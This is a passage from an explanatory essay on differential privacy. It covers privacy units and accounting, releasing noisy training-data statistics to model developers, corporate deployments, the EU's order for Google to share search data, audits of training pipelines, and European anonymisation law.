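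The reply is weaker if the relatives are ill because Jessie infected them, since their records then partly result from her condition. It is weaker still when other records contain copies of hers, such as a message that a doctor forwarded to three colleagues. In all these cases the hospital's ε of 1 is accurate, but the hospital shouldn't tell Jessie that it keeps an undecided observer's confidence below 73%.

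### A guarantee that lasts one day

The hospital could account for the forwarded message by making the person the privacy unit and counting all four copies as that person's data. A unit that covers too short a period causes the same kind of error, which is easy to overlook because the daily figure can be very small.

In Kazan and colleagues' subscription example, the reported figure was ρ = 0.01 per user per day. For a single release, their method implies that an observer who starts out 50% sure that someone uses the service will, with 99% probability, end up no more than about 65% sure. But a subscription lasts for a year, so the same fact affects every release, and the limit rose to 83% after a week, 96% after a month and over 99% after 58 days.

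This result isn't due to the choice of a 50% prior. Kazan and colleagues also calculate the largest possible rise in an observer's probability from any prior, which is 38 percentage points after a week, 67 after a month, and more than 98 after 202 days, enough to raise it from 1% to 99%.

These are upper limits, and the exact limits given earlier for Gaussian noise were lower. Over a full year, however, when the total ρ is 3.65, using the exact limits makes little difference. If the noise is Gaussian and the person affects each release as much as possible, even the median posterior is 97%.

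The daily figure is right for a fact about a single day, such as whether someone used the service last Tuesday. For a lasting fact, such as a subscription or a chronic illness, the organisation should add up ρ over the whole period in which the fact affects the releases. Kazan and colleagues mention another system that protects whether a user made a trip in a given week. That may be enough for someone who travels once a year, but a commuter's habits appear in all 52 weeks.

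### Disclosures missing from the account

A privacy-loss total can also use the right unit and still leave out some disclosures. The simplest omission is a figure published without noise. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a statistical agency publishes the exact average revenue of a sector with only two companies, which lets each company work out the other's revenue. No finite ε covers such a figure, just as none covers the census's exact state totals, so a privacy-loss total that counts only the noisy answers omits the largest disclosure.

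Exact figures about larger groups can expose individuals when combined. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes two kinds of attack that need only aggregate statistics. Reconstruction attacks recover an approximate value of a sensitive trait for everyone in a dataset, and tracing attacks determine whether a particular person is in it.

Informal looks at the data are harder to spot, because nobody publishes what they saw. Kazan and Reiter use infant deaths in Durham County, North Carolina, to illustrate how to avoid them. A hypothetical agency wants to publish a noisy count that doesn't misstate whether the county met a national target of 6.0 deaths per 1,000 births. The closer the true rate is to the target, the larger ε has to be. If the agency looked at the true rate before choosing ε, readers could infer from an unusually large value that the rate was probably close to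 6.0.

Kazan and Reiter therefore have the agency consider hypothetical rates. To keep the chance of a wrong report below 10% when the rate is 0.25 away from the target, the agency needs an ε of about 2.2. The actual rate in 2020 was 6.2, but the agency doesn't use that number to choose ε.

A decision not to publish can also reveal something, as when the hospital refused to answer a fourth question about Jessie. Bell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an owner publishes the data only when doing so would not help the adversary.

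A privacy figure can understate disclosure when it leaves out model tuning. Suppose a developer trains two models with DP-SGD, tests both on private records and publishes the one that makes fewer errors. If the models make the same number of errors on everyone else's records, Jessie's record decides which one the developer publishes. An observer who knows both models and the other test records can learn something about hers from the choice. The reported ε doesn't account for this disclosure because it covers only the training.

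Triastcyn and Faltings calculate their ε from the training data, so publishing it could leak information. They compared the distances between gradients for records inside and outside the training set and found no statistically significant difference. They consider a serious leak unlikely but have not proved a limit on how much information could leak.

Other organisations may hold the same records. Suppose the hospital and a pharmacy each publish a count of people who take a certain drug, with separate noise and ε = 1. Each ε is correct for its own count, but an undecided strong adversary who sees both counts can become 88% sure that Jessie takes the drug, compared with 73% from either count alone. The hospital can't include the pharmacy's count when it calculates the total privacy loss unless it knows that the count exists, and if the pharmacy publishes an exact count, the combined loss has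 no limit.

The hospital's own guarantee still holds in that situation, since its count can multiply anyone's odds by at most 2.7 whatever the pharmacy has published. A figure based on a realistic prior may become inaccurate, because the pharmacy's release changes what observers know and the prior the hospital assumed may no longer describe any of them.

A realised privacy loss calculated over all the answers can be too low for an observer who saw only some of them. If someone in the coin-toss survey says yes to one researcher and no to another, the realised loss for the two answers together is zero. But the first researcher's odds have tripled, and stay tripled unless that researcher learns the second answer. The summed epsilon doesn't have this weakness, because leaving out an answer can only make the sum smaller. An owner who reports a realised loss should therefore calculate it separately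 for each set of answers an observer might have seen, and report the largest.

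## How should statistics about training data be released to model developers?

Before answering the developer's first question, the hospital has to decide how much noise to add, what counts as one privacy unit and how long the developer may keep asking. These decisions are hard to reverse because the hospital can't take back numbers the developer has already seen.

### What developers ask for

A developer who can't read the training data can still learn a lot from aggregates. Each kind of request can single out someone unusual.

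| Statistic | Example | Who may stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Label counts | Patients who report a side effect, by age and clinic | The only patient over ninety at a small clinic |
| Word frequencies | How many patients use each drug name or misspelling | Someone whose surname appears in nobody else's messages |
| Error rates by subgroup | How often the model misreads messages in a minority language | The few patients who write in that language |
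| Topic summaries | A paragraph on what patients worry about | A patient whose unusual story becomes the example |
| Synthetic samples | Invented messages that resemble real ones | A patient whose message the generator copies |

A developer who receives one statistic often needs another. If the model misreads 20% of the messages in one language, the developer will want the same figure by age, clinic and topic to find the cause. The developer will also need new statistics as new messages arrive and each retrained model makes new errors. Search companies have a further reason to keep asking, because 15% of the queries that Google sees each day are new, according to *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*.

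Follow-up questions tend to concern smaller groups, where the same noise distorts the results more. Suppose the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every count. If the model makes errors for 800 of 4,000 patients, the noisy counts give an error rate within about one percentage point of the true 20%. If it makes errors for 8 of 40 patients, the noise is larger than the number of errors and the estimate is useless. Better privacy accounting can't fix this, because an accurate answer about a few people reveals a lot about each of them.

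A list of words can expose someone even without the word counts. If only Jessie's messages contain a certain surname, its presence on the list shows that her messages are in the data. To limit this risk, the hospital can publish only words whose noisy counts pass a threshold. With the same noise and a threshold of 120, a word that only one patient used would appear about once in 750 million releases, and the hospital can include that risk in δ. Ted describes a similar rule at Facebook in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Facebook used a differentially private count to drop web addresses that too few users had shared, but did not quantify the budget for that step.

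Topic summaries are harder to protect, because the hospital can't add Gaussian noise to a paragraph. *All posts*, the index of Ted's blog, lists research on extracting private information from insights written by language models, and attributes the problem to those systems' lack of robust privacy notions. A safer design is to write a list of topics without looking at the messages, have a model assign messages to them, and publish a noisy count of patients for each topic.

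Synthetic samples suit a developer who requests data repeatedly. If the hospital trains a generator under differential privacy, the developer can draw as many samples as they like without further privacy loss. The hospital uses more of its privacy budget only when it trains the generator again on the same patients. Ted lists a synthetic dataset about human trafficking, from Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, with ε = 12 and δ = 5.8 × 10^−6 for each victim, which is a weak worst-case guarantee for such a sensitive subject.

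### A release of 200 counts

Suppose the hospital publishes 200 counts of patients, and a single patient could be in all of them, so adding or removing one patient could change every count by 1. The hospital adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each count, so about 95% of the published counts are within 39 of the true values.

Each count has ρ = 1/(2 × 20²) = 0.00125, and the 200 counts together have ρ = 0.25. For a δ of one in a million, the simple conversion gives

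ε = 0.25 + 2√[0.25 × ln(1,000,000)] ≈ 4.0.

Under a pure guarantee of ε = 4.0, an undecided observer could become 98% sure that a patient's record was in the data. The usual effect of this release is much smaller. For a patient who is in every count, the privacy loss is normally distributed with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.5. A strong adversary who starts out 50% sure that the patient's record is in the data ends up about 56% sure at the median and about 80% sure at the 95th percentile. In about 36% of releases, the adversary's belief moves away from the truth.

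The same release has less effect on an adversary whose prior is 1%. The median posterior is about 1.3% and the 95th percentile is about 4%.

If the hospital used Laplace noise with the same variance, each count would have an ε of about 0.071, for a sum of about 14.1. Much of the difference from 4.0 comes from how the privacy losses are added, since converting through zCDP lowers the Laplace total to about 5.8 at the same δ. But Laplace noise also reveals more here, because its sharp peak makes small shifts easier to detect over many counts. The adversary's median posterior rises to about 62%, with a 95th percentile of about 89%. Gaussian noise is the better choice for a large batch of overlapping counts.

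The next table changes one feature of the release at a time. The posteriors are for a strong adversary with a 50% prior. The target is in the data, and their record affects the counts as much as the release in that row allows.

| Release | ρ for that patient | ε at δ = 10^−6 | Median posterior | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 counts, noise 20 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 56% | 80% |
| 2,000 counts, noise 20 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 92% | 99.8% |
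| 2,000 counts, noise 63 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 56% | 80% |
| 200 counts, each patient in at most 20 | 0.025 | 1.2 | 51% | 60% |
| 200 counts of messages, three per patient in each | 2.25 | 13.4 | 90% | 99.7% |

If the hospital releases ten times as many counts with the same noise, an adversary who would have learned little from the original release can usually answer the question. To keep the original guarantee for 2,000 counts, the hospital has to raise the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to about 63. That much noise may be acceptable for counts in the tens of thousands, but not for a subgroup of 100.

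A count that a patient's data can't affect uses none of that patient's ρ. If the hospital limits each patient to 200 different words, it can publish frequencies for a vocabulary of 50,000 words with the same ρ of 0.25, plus the small δ for the threshold. The limit biases the frequencies somewhat, because the hospital ignores some of the words from patients who exceed it.

The last row shows the effect of a smaller privacy unit. If the hospital counts messages instead of patients, it can truthfully report ρ = 0.25 per message. But a patient with three messages in every count changes each total by 3, and ρ grows with the square of that change, so the patient's ρ is 2.25. For a patient with ten messages in every count, it is 25. The hospital can avoid this by counting patients, so that someone who mentions a drug ten times adds only 1 to that drug's count.

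### Choosing the terms of access

Continuing access causes much more privacy loss than a single release. If the hospital repeats the 200 counts every month with fresh noise, a patient included in every release has a total ρ of 3 after a year, and the adversary's median posterior is about 95%. Keeping the annual total at 0.25 would require a standard deviation of about 69 in each monthly release. The hospital should therefore ask how often the developer will use new figures, because quarterly releases under the same annual total would need a standard deviation of only 40.

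Repeated requests for the same figure don't have to use any more privacy budget. The hospital can store its noisy answer and return it to every developer who asks. Two developers who pool their answers then learn no more than either already knew, whereas adding fresh noise for each would double ρ.

Accuracy depends even more on where the noise is added. Suppose 100,000 patients' phones each added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every yes-or-no answer, recorded as 1 or 0. Each patient's ρ would still be 0.25, but the noise in each total would have a standard deviation of about 6,300 instead of 20. Central noise makes more sense because the hospital already holds the messages, so local noise would greatly reduce accuracy without hiding anything from the hospital.

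If the questions are fixed in advance, the owner can check for overlaps before choosing the noise. If the 200 counts consist of 20 tables, each dividing patients into ten age bands, each patient is in at most 20 counts. The hospital can then keep ρ at 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 6.3. With adaptive questions, it doesn't know which counts will overlap, so it has to assume the worst case for privacy loss as each question arrives.

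A developer looking for the cause of an error needs to ask some adaptive questions. One compromise is to use half of the ρ of 0.25 for the fixed batch, with a noise standard deviation of about 28, and the other half for up to 100 later counts, with a noise standard deviation of 20. As in Jessie's case, the rule for refusing a question must depend only on public information.

The simple conversion gave ε = 4.0 for the 200 counts. The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives a tighter bound, about 3.3 at the same δ. The hospital could use the difference in three ways.

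| Choice | Counts | Noise | Reported ε | Median posterior | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap | 200 | 20 | 3.3 | 56% | 80% |
| Add less noise | 200 | 17 | 4.0 | 59% | 85% |
| Answer more questions | 280 | 20 | 4.0 | 59% | 85% |

Lowering the cap doesn't give patients any new protection from the first 200 counts, because those counts and their noise stay the same. It does stop the hospital from using the difference later. Adding less noise or releasing more counts would help the developer but let observers learn slightly more. If the developer has enough counts but can't measure errors in small groups, adding less noise is the best use of the difference. If the developer has no specific need for more accuracy or more counts, the hospital should lower the cap.

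### Company systems for usage statistics

Apple collects statistics from phones and computers, which add noise to the data before sending it. Ted's list, which draws on Apple's published overview and paper, gives a pure ε per user per day of 4 for finding popular emoji and 16 for discovering new words for the keyboard to suggest, although current settings may differ. Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the reports, which would presumably give a stronger guarantee against someone who sees only the pooled data.

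At an ε of 16, the guarantee allows an undecided observer to become almost certain of a fact about a user from one day's reports. For a lasting habit, such as typing the same unusual word every day, the losses also add up from day to day, as they do with the daily subscription statistics.

In Google's system for finding new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard, the privacy guarantee depends heavily on the choice of observer. The local ε is 10, and Ted gives a corresponding central guarantee of ε = 0.32 with δ = 10^−10. Both guarantees are per word, and each user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. For a user who contributes all 60, the central epsilons add up to a limit of 19.2, although better accounting would probably lower it.

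LinkedIn's system is closer to the hospital's: marketers send repeated queries about the users who engage with their content. Each answer has ε = 0.15 and δ = 10^−10, and a monthly cap limits the total to ε = 34.9 and δ = 7 × 10^−9 for each user and analyst. LinkedIn also gives the same answer when someone repeats a query on the same day, so nobody can average away the noise by asking again. The cap is so high that its worst-case guarantee is weak, and it resets each month. The small ε per query and the stored answers probably protect users more than the cap does.

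To measure error rates by subgroup, a developer first has to know who belongs to each group. LinkedIn estimates users' race and ethnicity in a system that satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 4.5 per user, and uses the results to help measure bias in its AI features.

### Google's search data

Some developers want individual records, particularly rare ones, instead of statistics. The largest current dispute over such access concerns Google Search. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised data about queries, clicks and rankings with rival search engines. PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed most of the European Commission's reasoning, reports that Google's first offer, in March 2024, included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. This rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries,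 and only one company took a licence.

The Commission therefore specified the terms itself on July 16, 2026. Sharing must begin in January 2027, according to its press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google appealed on September 29 (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026) and, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), asked the court to suspend the order.

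The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, lists the conditions for access. A recipient must have offered a search engine in the EU for at least two years, or be a newer company with more than €50 million in capital investment. It also needs an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by certain high-risk countries. Before a recipient receives any data, an independent auditor must approve its safeguards.

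Chatbots that search the web qualify. The Commission found that their search components crawl, index and rank pages as other search engines do, although Google argued that the chatbots were virtual assistants. A chatbot provider can use the data to improve how its product finds web pages, but not to train its general-purpose language model.

Google must prepare the data in daily batches, with one record for each query. The main steps are as follows.

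1. Remove account details, IP addresses, exact times and other identifying attributes.
2. Split each query into words and items such as names and addresses, and drop the query unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each item within 13 months.
3. Drop queries longer than a limit set for each language, which 95% of unique queries fall below.
4. Replace the location with a large region, and check that at least 1,000 signed-in users that day share the same region, language and type of device. If they don't, use the country instead, and drop the record if the group is still too small.
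5. Link up to three successive queries when a user is refining the same search.

The Commission puts 95% of users in groups of at least 29,000, while Ted's figure for the minimum size is 25,000. These measures protect the person who typed a query but not the people named in it. If Alice searches for Bob, recipients may see Bob's name but must not be able to tell that Alice searched for him.

None of these measures provides differential privacy. Ted, whom the Commission paid to help design the method, explains that a guarantee against every attacker would be largely incompatible with making the data useful. In the 200-count example, this is because noise with a standard deviation of 20 hides whether one person is in a count, so it also hides whether anyone typed a query that only one person has ever used. Google's rivals lack these rare queries. According to PPC Land, between 80% and 90% of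 queries over 13 months were each typed by only one user, and the Commission's 50-user rule removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

The Commission instead asks what a realistic attacker could infer. The remaining risk is too high if an attacker has a significant probability of identifying, with high certainty, either a chosen person's searches or the person who made a randomly chosen search. It is also too high if fairly simple methods could identify many users. Contracts and audits must then reduce any remaining risk. This test is close to Bayesian because it concerns how sure an attacker could become, but the criteria don't include numerical thresholds for "significant" or "high".

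Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the April draft in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* because it checked words and metadata separately. A query made entirely of common words can still be unique, and so can the combination of a query with a region and device. They preferred k-anonymity, which would release a record only if at least k people shared the whole combination, and suggested altering rare records instead of deleting them. The final version raised the metadata threshold from 50 users to 1,000 but still doesn't apply it to the query text.

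In an exercise similar to a worst-case analysis, Google searched a week of Irish data for the records that were easiest to trace and reported identifying several people in under two hours. The Commission replied that Google had selected extreme cases, that a team of 10 to 15 engineers had worked without the contractual controls, and that nobody had shown that random users or large numbers of people were at risk. A few people can be easy to identify while the average risk stays low, and the Commission's standard permits that outcome, whereas differential privacy would not.

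The Commission's experts tested whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same user. For moderately similar queries in a group of 1,000, the chance of a correct match was as low as 10%, and for unrelated queries it was close to that of a random guess. For very similar queries in a group of 5,000, it was about 50%. PPC Land notes that the testing report originally gave this last figure as 20%, which the Commission called a clerical error.

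This evidence is weakest on repeated releases. A recipient can receive daily data for up to five years, or about 1,800 batches. The 1,000-user check applies to each day separately. Neither the Commission's summary nor PPC Land's account of the anonymisation steps describes a running total of privacy loss. Google objected that the experts' tests concentrated on linking queries within the same day.

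Suppose Jessie searches every morning for the same unusual combination of common words. The query appears in one region from Monday to Thursday and in another on Friday. A colleague at a rival search company who knows that she travelled between the two regions could work out from the series of daily batches that the searches were hers, even though each batch could pass the daily checks.

The contracts address this risk in other ways. Recipients must delete the data after 13 months, keep them separate from other datasets, and not try to link one person's records beyond the short groups that Google supplies. Auditors check compliance within the first six months and then every year. These rules make it harder for the colleague to act on what the records show, but they don't limit how much 13 months of records could reveal. The Commission reviews the measures every two years and can reopen the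 decision if new tests show that the anonymisation doesn't work. A good first test would be whether attackers can link queries across a full 13 months of batches.

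## Does the gap change an audit of data access by a training pipeline?

A data-access audit checks what a training pipeline read or queried, and whether it stayed within its limits. Suppose the hospital gives the developer's pipeline the patients' messages without noise. No finite ε bounds the privacy loss from this access, so there is no worst-case cap to compare with the actual loss. The auditor checks who had permission to read the messages, which ones the pipeline opened, where it copied them and when someone deleted the copies.

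Training with differential privacy doesn't remove these questions. DP-SGD calculates a gradient from each raw record before it adds noise, so its ε limits what the finished model reveals, but not what the engineers who run the pipeline can read. If a folder of messages is left on a shared server, anyone with access can read them without any noise. NIST warned in the December 2023 draft of its guidelines that a leak of sensitive raw data completely nullifies any differential privacy guarantee for that dataset.

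The gap affects only some of the auditor's questions, and only where someone gets information through a privacy mechanism, such as the hospital's system for noisy counts or a privately trained model.

| Audit question | Can the gap change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Did the queries exhaust the privacy budget? | Yes, if the accounting was loose |
| Which of two suppliers protects people better? | Yes, if each reported only one ε and δ |
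| How much did a release reveal about a patient? | Yes, the loss may be far below the cap |
| Did anyone read or keep raw records without permission? | No |
| Is the query log complete? | No |
| Does the guarantee cover a person or a single message? | No |
| Did the software add the right noise? | No |

### Budgets, complaints and faults

Suppose the hospital's contract caps ε at 3.5 with a δ of one in a million, and the developer has received the 200 counts described earlier, each with a noise standard deviation of 20. Under the simple conversion from zCDP, the total ε passes the cap at the 158th count and reaches 4.0 by the last. The exact formula gives 3.3 for all 200, so the auditor should find no breach unless the contract requires the simple conversion.

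Likewise, if the exact total had been 4.5, the hospital would have broken its rule even if the noise happened to hide everyone well, because it had allowed a larger risk than it promised.

The actual answers matter more when a patient complains after a release. Suppose an employee of the developer leaks the 200 counts, and Jessie's record is in all of them. An auditor who can see the true counts can compare the probability of the published numbers with and without her record. For Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is

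L = (2S + k) / (2σ²),

where k is the number of counts and S is the total noise added to them. If the published counts are on average 1 higher than the true ones, S is 200 and L is 0.75. A strong adversary who began 50% sure that her record was in the data would now be 68% sure. If the published counts are on average 1 lower, L is −0.25 and the adversary would be 44% sure. A pure guarantee of ε = 3.3 would have allowed 96%.

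None of these calculations can make up for missing entries in the query log. If the log lists 200 counts but the developer received 2,000, both the total ε and Jessie's loss leave out most of the answers. The auditor can look for omissions by comparing the hospital's log with the figures in the developer's files.

Using the wrong privacy unit is just as serious. As in the earlier count of messages, a patient's privacy loss can be far above the reported figure, however carefully the hospital adds up the losses from its queries.

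The formulas also hold only if the software added the stated noise. A coding error that sets the standard deviation to 2 instead of 20 makes ρ 100 times larger. The auditor can catch this by running the mechanism thousands of times on invented data and measuring the spread of the answers. That test would miss a random number generator whose output an insider could predict. Attacks on the mechanism can expose some such faults, but an unsuccessful attack does not prove that the code is correct. NIST's draft compares writing such software to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommends using existing libraries where possible.

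### The record an auditor needs

To recalculate the guarantee and investigate a complaint, the auditor needs a record that someone kept while the system was running.

| Item | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Mechanism, noise distribution and software version | Recalculate the guarantee and test the code |
| Neighbour definition | Tell whether ε covers adding, removing or replacing a record |
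| Privacy unit | Work out the loss for a whole person |
| Central or local model | Establish who held the true data |
| Every query, answer, time and recipient | Reconstruct what each observer saw |
| Every refusal and the rule behind it | Check that refusals did not depend on the records |
| Full guarantee | Calculate ε at any δ and add later releases |

For Gaussian counts, the full guarantee can be a single value of μ or ρ for each answer. For other mechanisms, it may be a table of false-alarm and detection rates. One pair of ε and δ does not specify the full guarantee, because many mechanisms can satisfy the same pair.

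The ordinary log should not contain the random seed, the starting value the software used to generate its noise. Anyone with the seed and the code can recreate the noise and subtract it from the published answers. If the auditor needs the seed to check a run, the hospital should protect it as carefully as the messages, then delete it.

The record should also cover training data that the supplier leaves out of its privacy accounting. Cyffers criticises the common practice of training a model on public data without differential privacy, then fine-tuning it on private data with a small ε. If the public data contain copies of the private records, the ε covers only part of the training. Suppose Jessie posted one of her messages on a public forum and the developer collected it for pretraining. The fine-tuning ε would still be correct, but it would not limit what the finished model could reveal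 about that message. Finding the duplicate requires an audit of everything the pipeline read, not just a check of the fine-tuning calculation.

Cyffers argues more generally that the main obstacle to using differential privacy is estimating the risk in a particular setting, not choosing ε, and that any rigorous alternative would also require this estimate. People's expectations of privacy depend on who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what it contains and the terms on which it is shared. No privacy metric captures all five, so the auditor should record the recipient and purpose of each release as well as its ε. This supports Cyffers's position, although a hospital that has described its setting well must still choose a value for ε.

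### Who may see the loss from the actual answers?

An audit report should give both the cap, which limits the loss the hospital risked, and the loss that actually resulted from the answers. A regulator could greatly overestimate the harm from the leaked counts if the report gave only the cap, and could mistake a careless but lucky hospital for a safe one if the report gave only the loss.

The auditor also has to state which possibilities the loss compares. Jessie's loss of 0.75 compares the presence and absence of a record whose contents the adversary already knows. The realised privacy loss covers every record she might have, so if she could belong to any combination of the 200 groups, it would typically be about 8, more than twice the ε of 3.3. With so many combinations, one nearly always fits the noise very well and another very badly. An observer would probably not have chosen those two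 before seeing the counts, so the larger figure poorly describes what anyone learned about Jessie from the leak.

For counts from a central database, only people who are already allowed to see the true records should see this loss. As with the single count earlier, publishing the loss beside the noisy answers would reveal the exact sum of the 200 counts. The hospital shouldn't show the loss even to Jessie, because the exact sum also depends on other patients. Publishing a verdict such as "no patient's loss exceeded 1" would also leak information about the true counts, though less of it.

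The hospital can instead publish what it expected before it drew the noise, such as the median and 95th-percentile posteriors given earlier for the 200 counts. These depend only on the mechanism. The local model does not need this substitute, because Pan's method calculates the realised loss without the true record.

### Reporting the guarantee of a trained model

An auditor comparing suppliers of trained models often has only one ε and one δ for each, so the earlier warning from Gomez and colleagues about epsilons calculated at different deltas applies. For example, supplier A might report ε = 6 and supplier B ε = 8, both for Gaussian noise, but with A using a δ 10,000 times as large as B's.

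| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported guarantee | ε = 6 at δ = 10^−5 | ε = 8 at δ = 10^−9 |
| ε at δ = 10^−5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| ε at δ = 10^−9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| μ | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | 15% | 14% |

B is more private at both values of δ and at every false-alarm rate. The difference is small, but a buyer who ranked the suppliers by their reported epsilons would choose the less private one.

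Gomez and colleagues therefore prefer to report μ, which they calculate for a trained model in three steps.

1. Use a numerical accountant to find the lowest possible rate of missed detections at each false-alarm rate.
2. Find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never promises more protection than this exact curve.
3. Measure the regret, which is how far the exact curve would have to shift towards weaker protection, in both error rates at once, before the Gaussian curve was at least as protective everywhere.

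If the regret is below 0.01, μ overstates an attacker's best advantage (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) by at most two percentage points. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, Kulynych reports a regret of 0.1% for the image classifier trained in 2,000 steps with a μ of 1.57, compared with 21% for the usual pair of ε = 8 and δ = 10^−5.

As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues expect a regret below 0.01 for DP-SGD when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 rounds. VaultGemma's σ is about 0.61, so the rule doesn't cover it, and an auditor would have to calculate its regret before treating μ as a complete description.

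The format suits some mechanisms poorly. For randomised response, μ greatly understates the protection at low false-alarm rates, and the regret in their example is 0.058. A mechanism known only by one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero might have no finite μ, because δ could allow a complete disclosure. In such cases, they recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as the full curve or ρ, alongside the usual ε.

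The value of μ also limits the success of attacks other than membership inference. For the hospital's 200 counts, μ is about 0.71, so an attacker with a 1% chance of guessing a patient's sensitive value without the counts has at most about a 5% chance with them. This limit is easier to discuss with a regulator than an ε of 3.3, but it is still a worst-case limit and doesn't take the published answers into account.

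### Labels, registries and NIST's guidelines

A better number is useful only if the supplier explains what it covers. Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 experts in 2024 for *We Need a Standard*, which proposes a privacy label like the nutrition label on food. The experts agreed that ε, δ and the privacy unit were vital, and wanted details such as whether the system used the central or local model. They agreed less about normal ranges for some parameters. A label could therefore help an auditor find missing information without settling which values are acceptable.

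Even specialists can misread an incomplete description. Dibia and colleagues cite a data release whose creators described its privacy unit confusingly. Researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than claimed, and the creators had to publish a clarification.

A public registry would let auditors compare a system with similar ones. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, propose one that NIST would host. They expect it to help policymakers ask why a system lacks protections that comparable systems have. Participation would be voluntary, and the proposal was still under revision in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. Comparisons would also be less useful if most companies used a large ε, because a large ε would then look normal.

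*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST's final guidance on judging suppliers' claims, arranges the conditions for a meaningful guarantee in a pyramid. It also describes privacy hazards, which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system. In the 2023 draft, each layer depends on those below it, including data security and correct algorithms, so an evaluator has to examine all of them. The draft also warned against directly comparing guarantees with different privacy units, even when ε and δ are the same. It called for a standard for certifying systems, since most buyers cannot check the details themselves.

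### What European law asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on how to decide whether data are anonymous (*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*). The consultation closed on October 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

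Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if the chance of identifying that person by means someone is reasonably likely to use is insignificant. Data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The 200 counts might be anonymous for the developer while the underlying messages remain personal data for the hospital. But if the developer works on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the hospital's position, so the hospital can't avoid the law by hiring a contractor.

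The EDPB offers three criteria for testing a release.

- No record isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to the same person's record elsewhere.
- No inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, but further analysis is needed if they fail any of them. The inference criterion also applies to query systems, AI models and synthetic data, and it covers membership inference.

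A conclusion is not meaningful in this sense if it comes from general knowledge or facts about the population as a whole. One way to check is to compare what an observer can infer from the release with what they could infer from a version made without the person's records. Kasiviswanathan and Smith made a similar comparison for Alice, and the EDPB's notes also refer to prior and posterior beliefs.

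Noisy releases will differ even when they come from identical data, so an auditor who compared one noisy count made with Jessie's record to another made without it would mostly be comparing noise. It is better to calculate how probable the published answers were with and without her record, which gives the privacy loss. A small loss is evidence that a particular conclusion about Jessie did not come from her record, so the gap can affect the legal analysis.

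A small privacy loss for Jessie does not make the whole release anonymous, because the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for everyone in the data. The EDPB also recommends safety margins, as attackers may gain new information and better techniques. A worst-case cap helps here because it holds whatever an observer learns later. But "insignificant" is a legal standard that depends on the circumstances, so neither a cap nor a measured loss is enough on its own to show that the release is anonymous.

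The hospital must document how it anonymised the data and tested the result, and keep that documentation. The query log and the full guarantee would naturally belong in it. A contract that forbids the developer from identifying patients can support technical protection, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Neither this requirement nor the European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary calls for an account of privacy loss. The template covers the types and sources of data and some of the processing, so a provider can complete it without reporting an ε, a μ or a query log.
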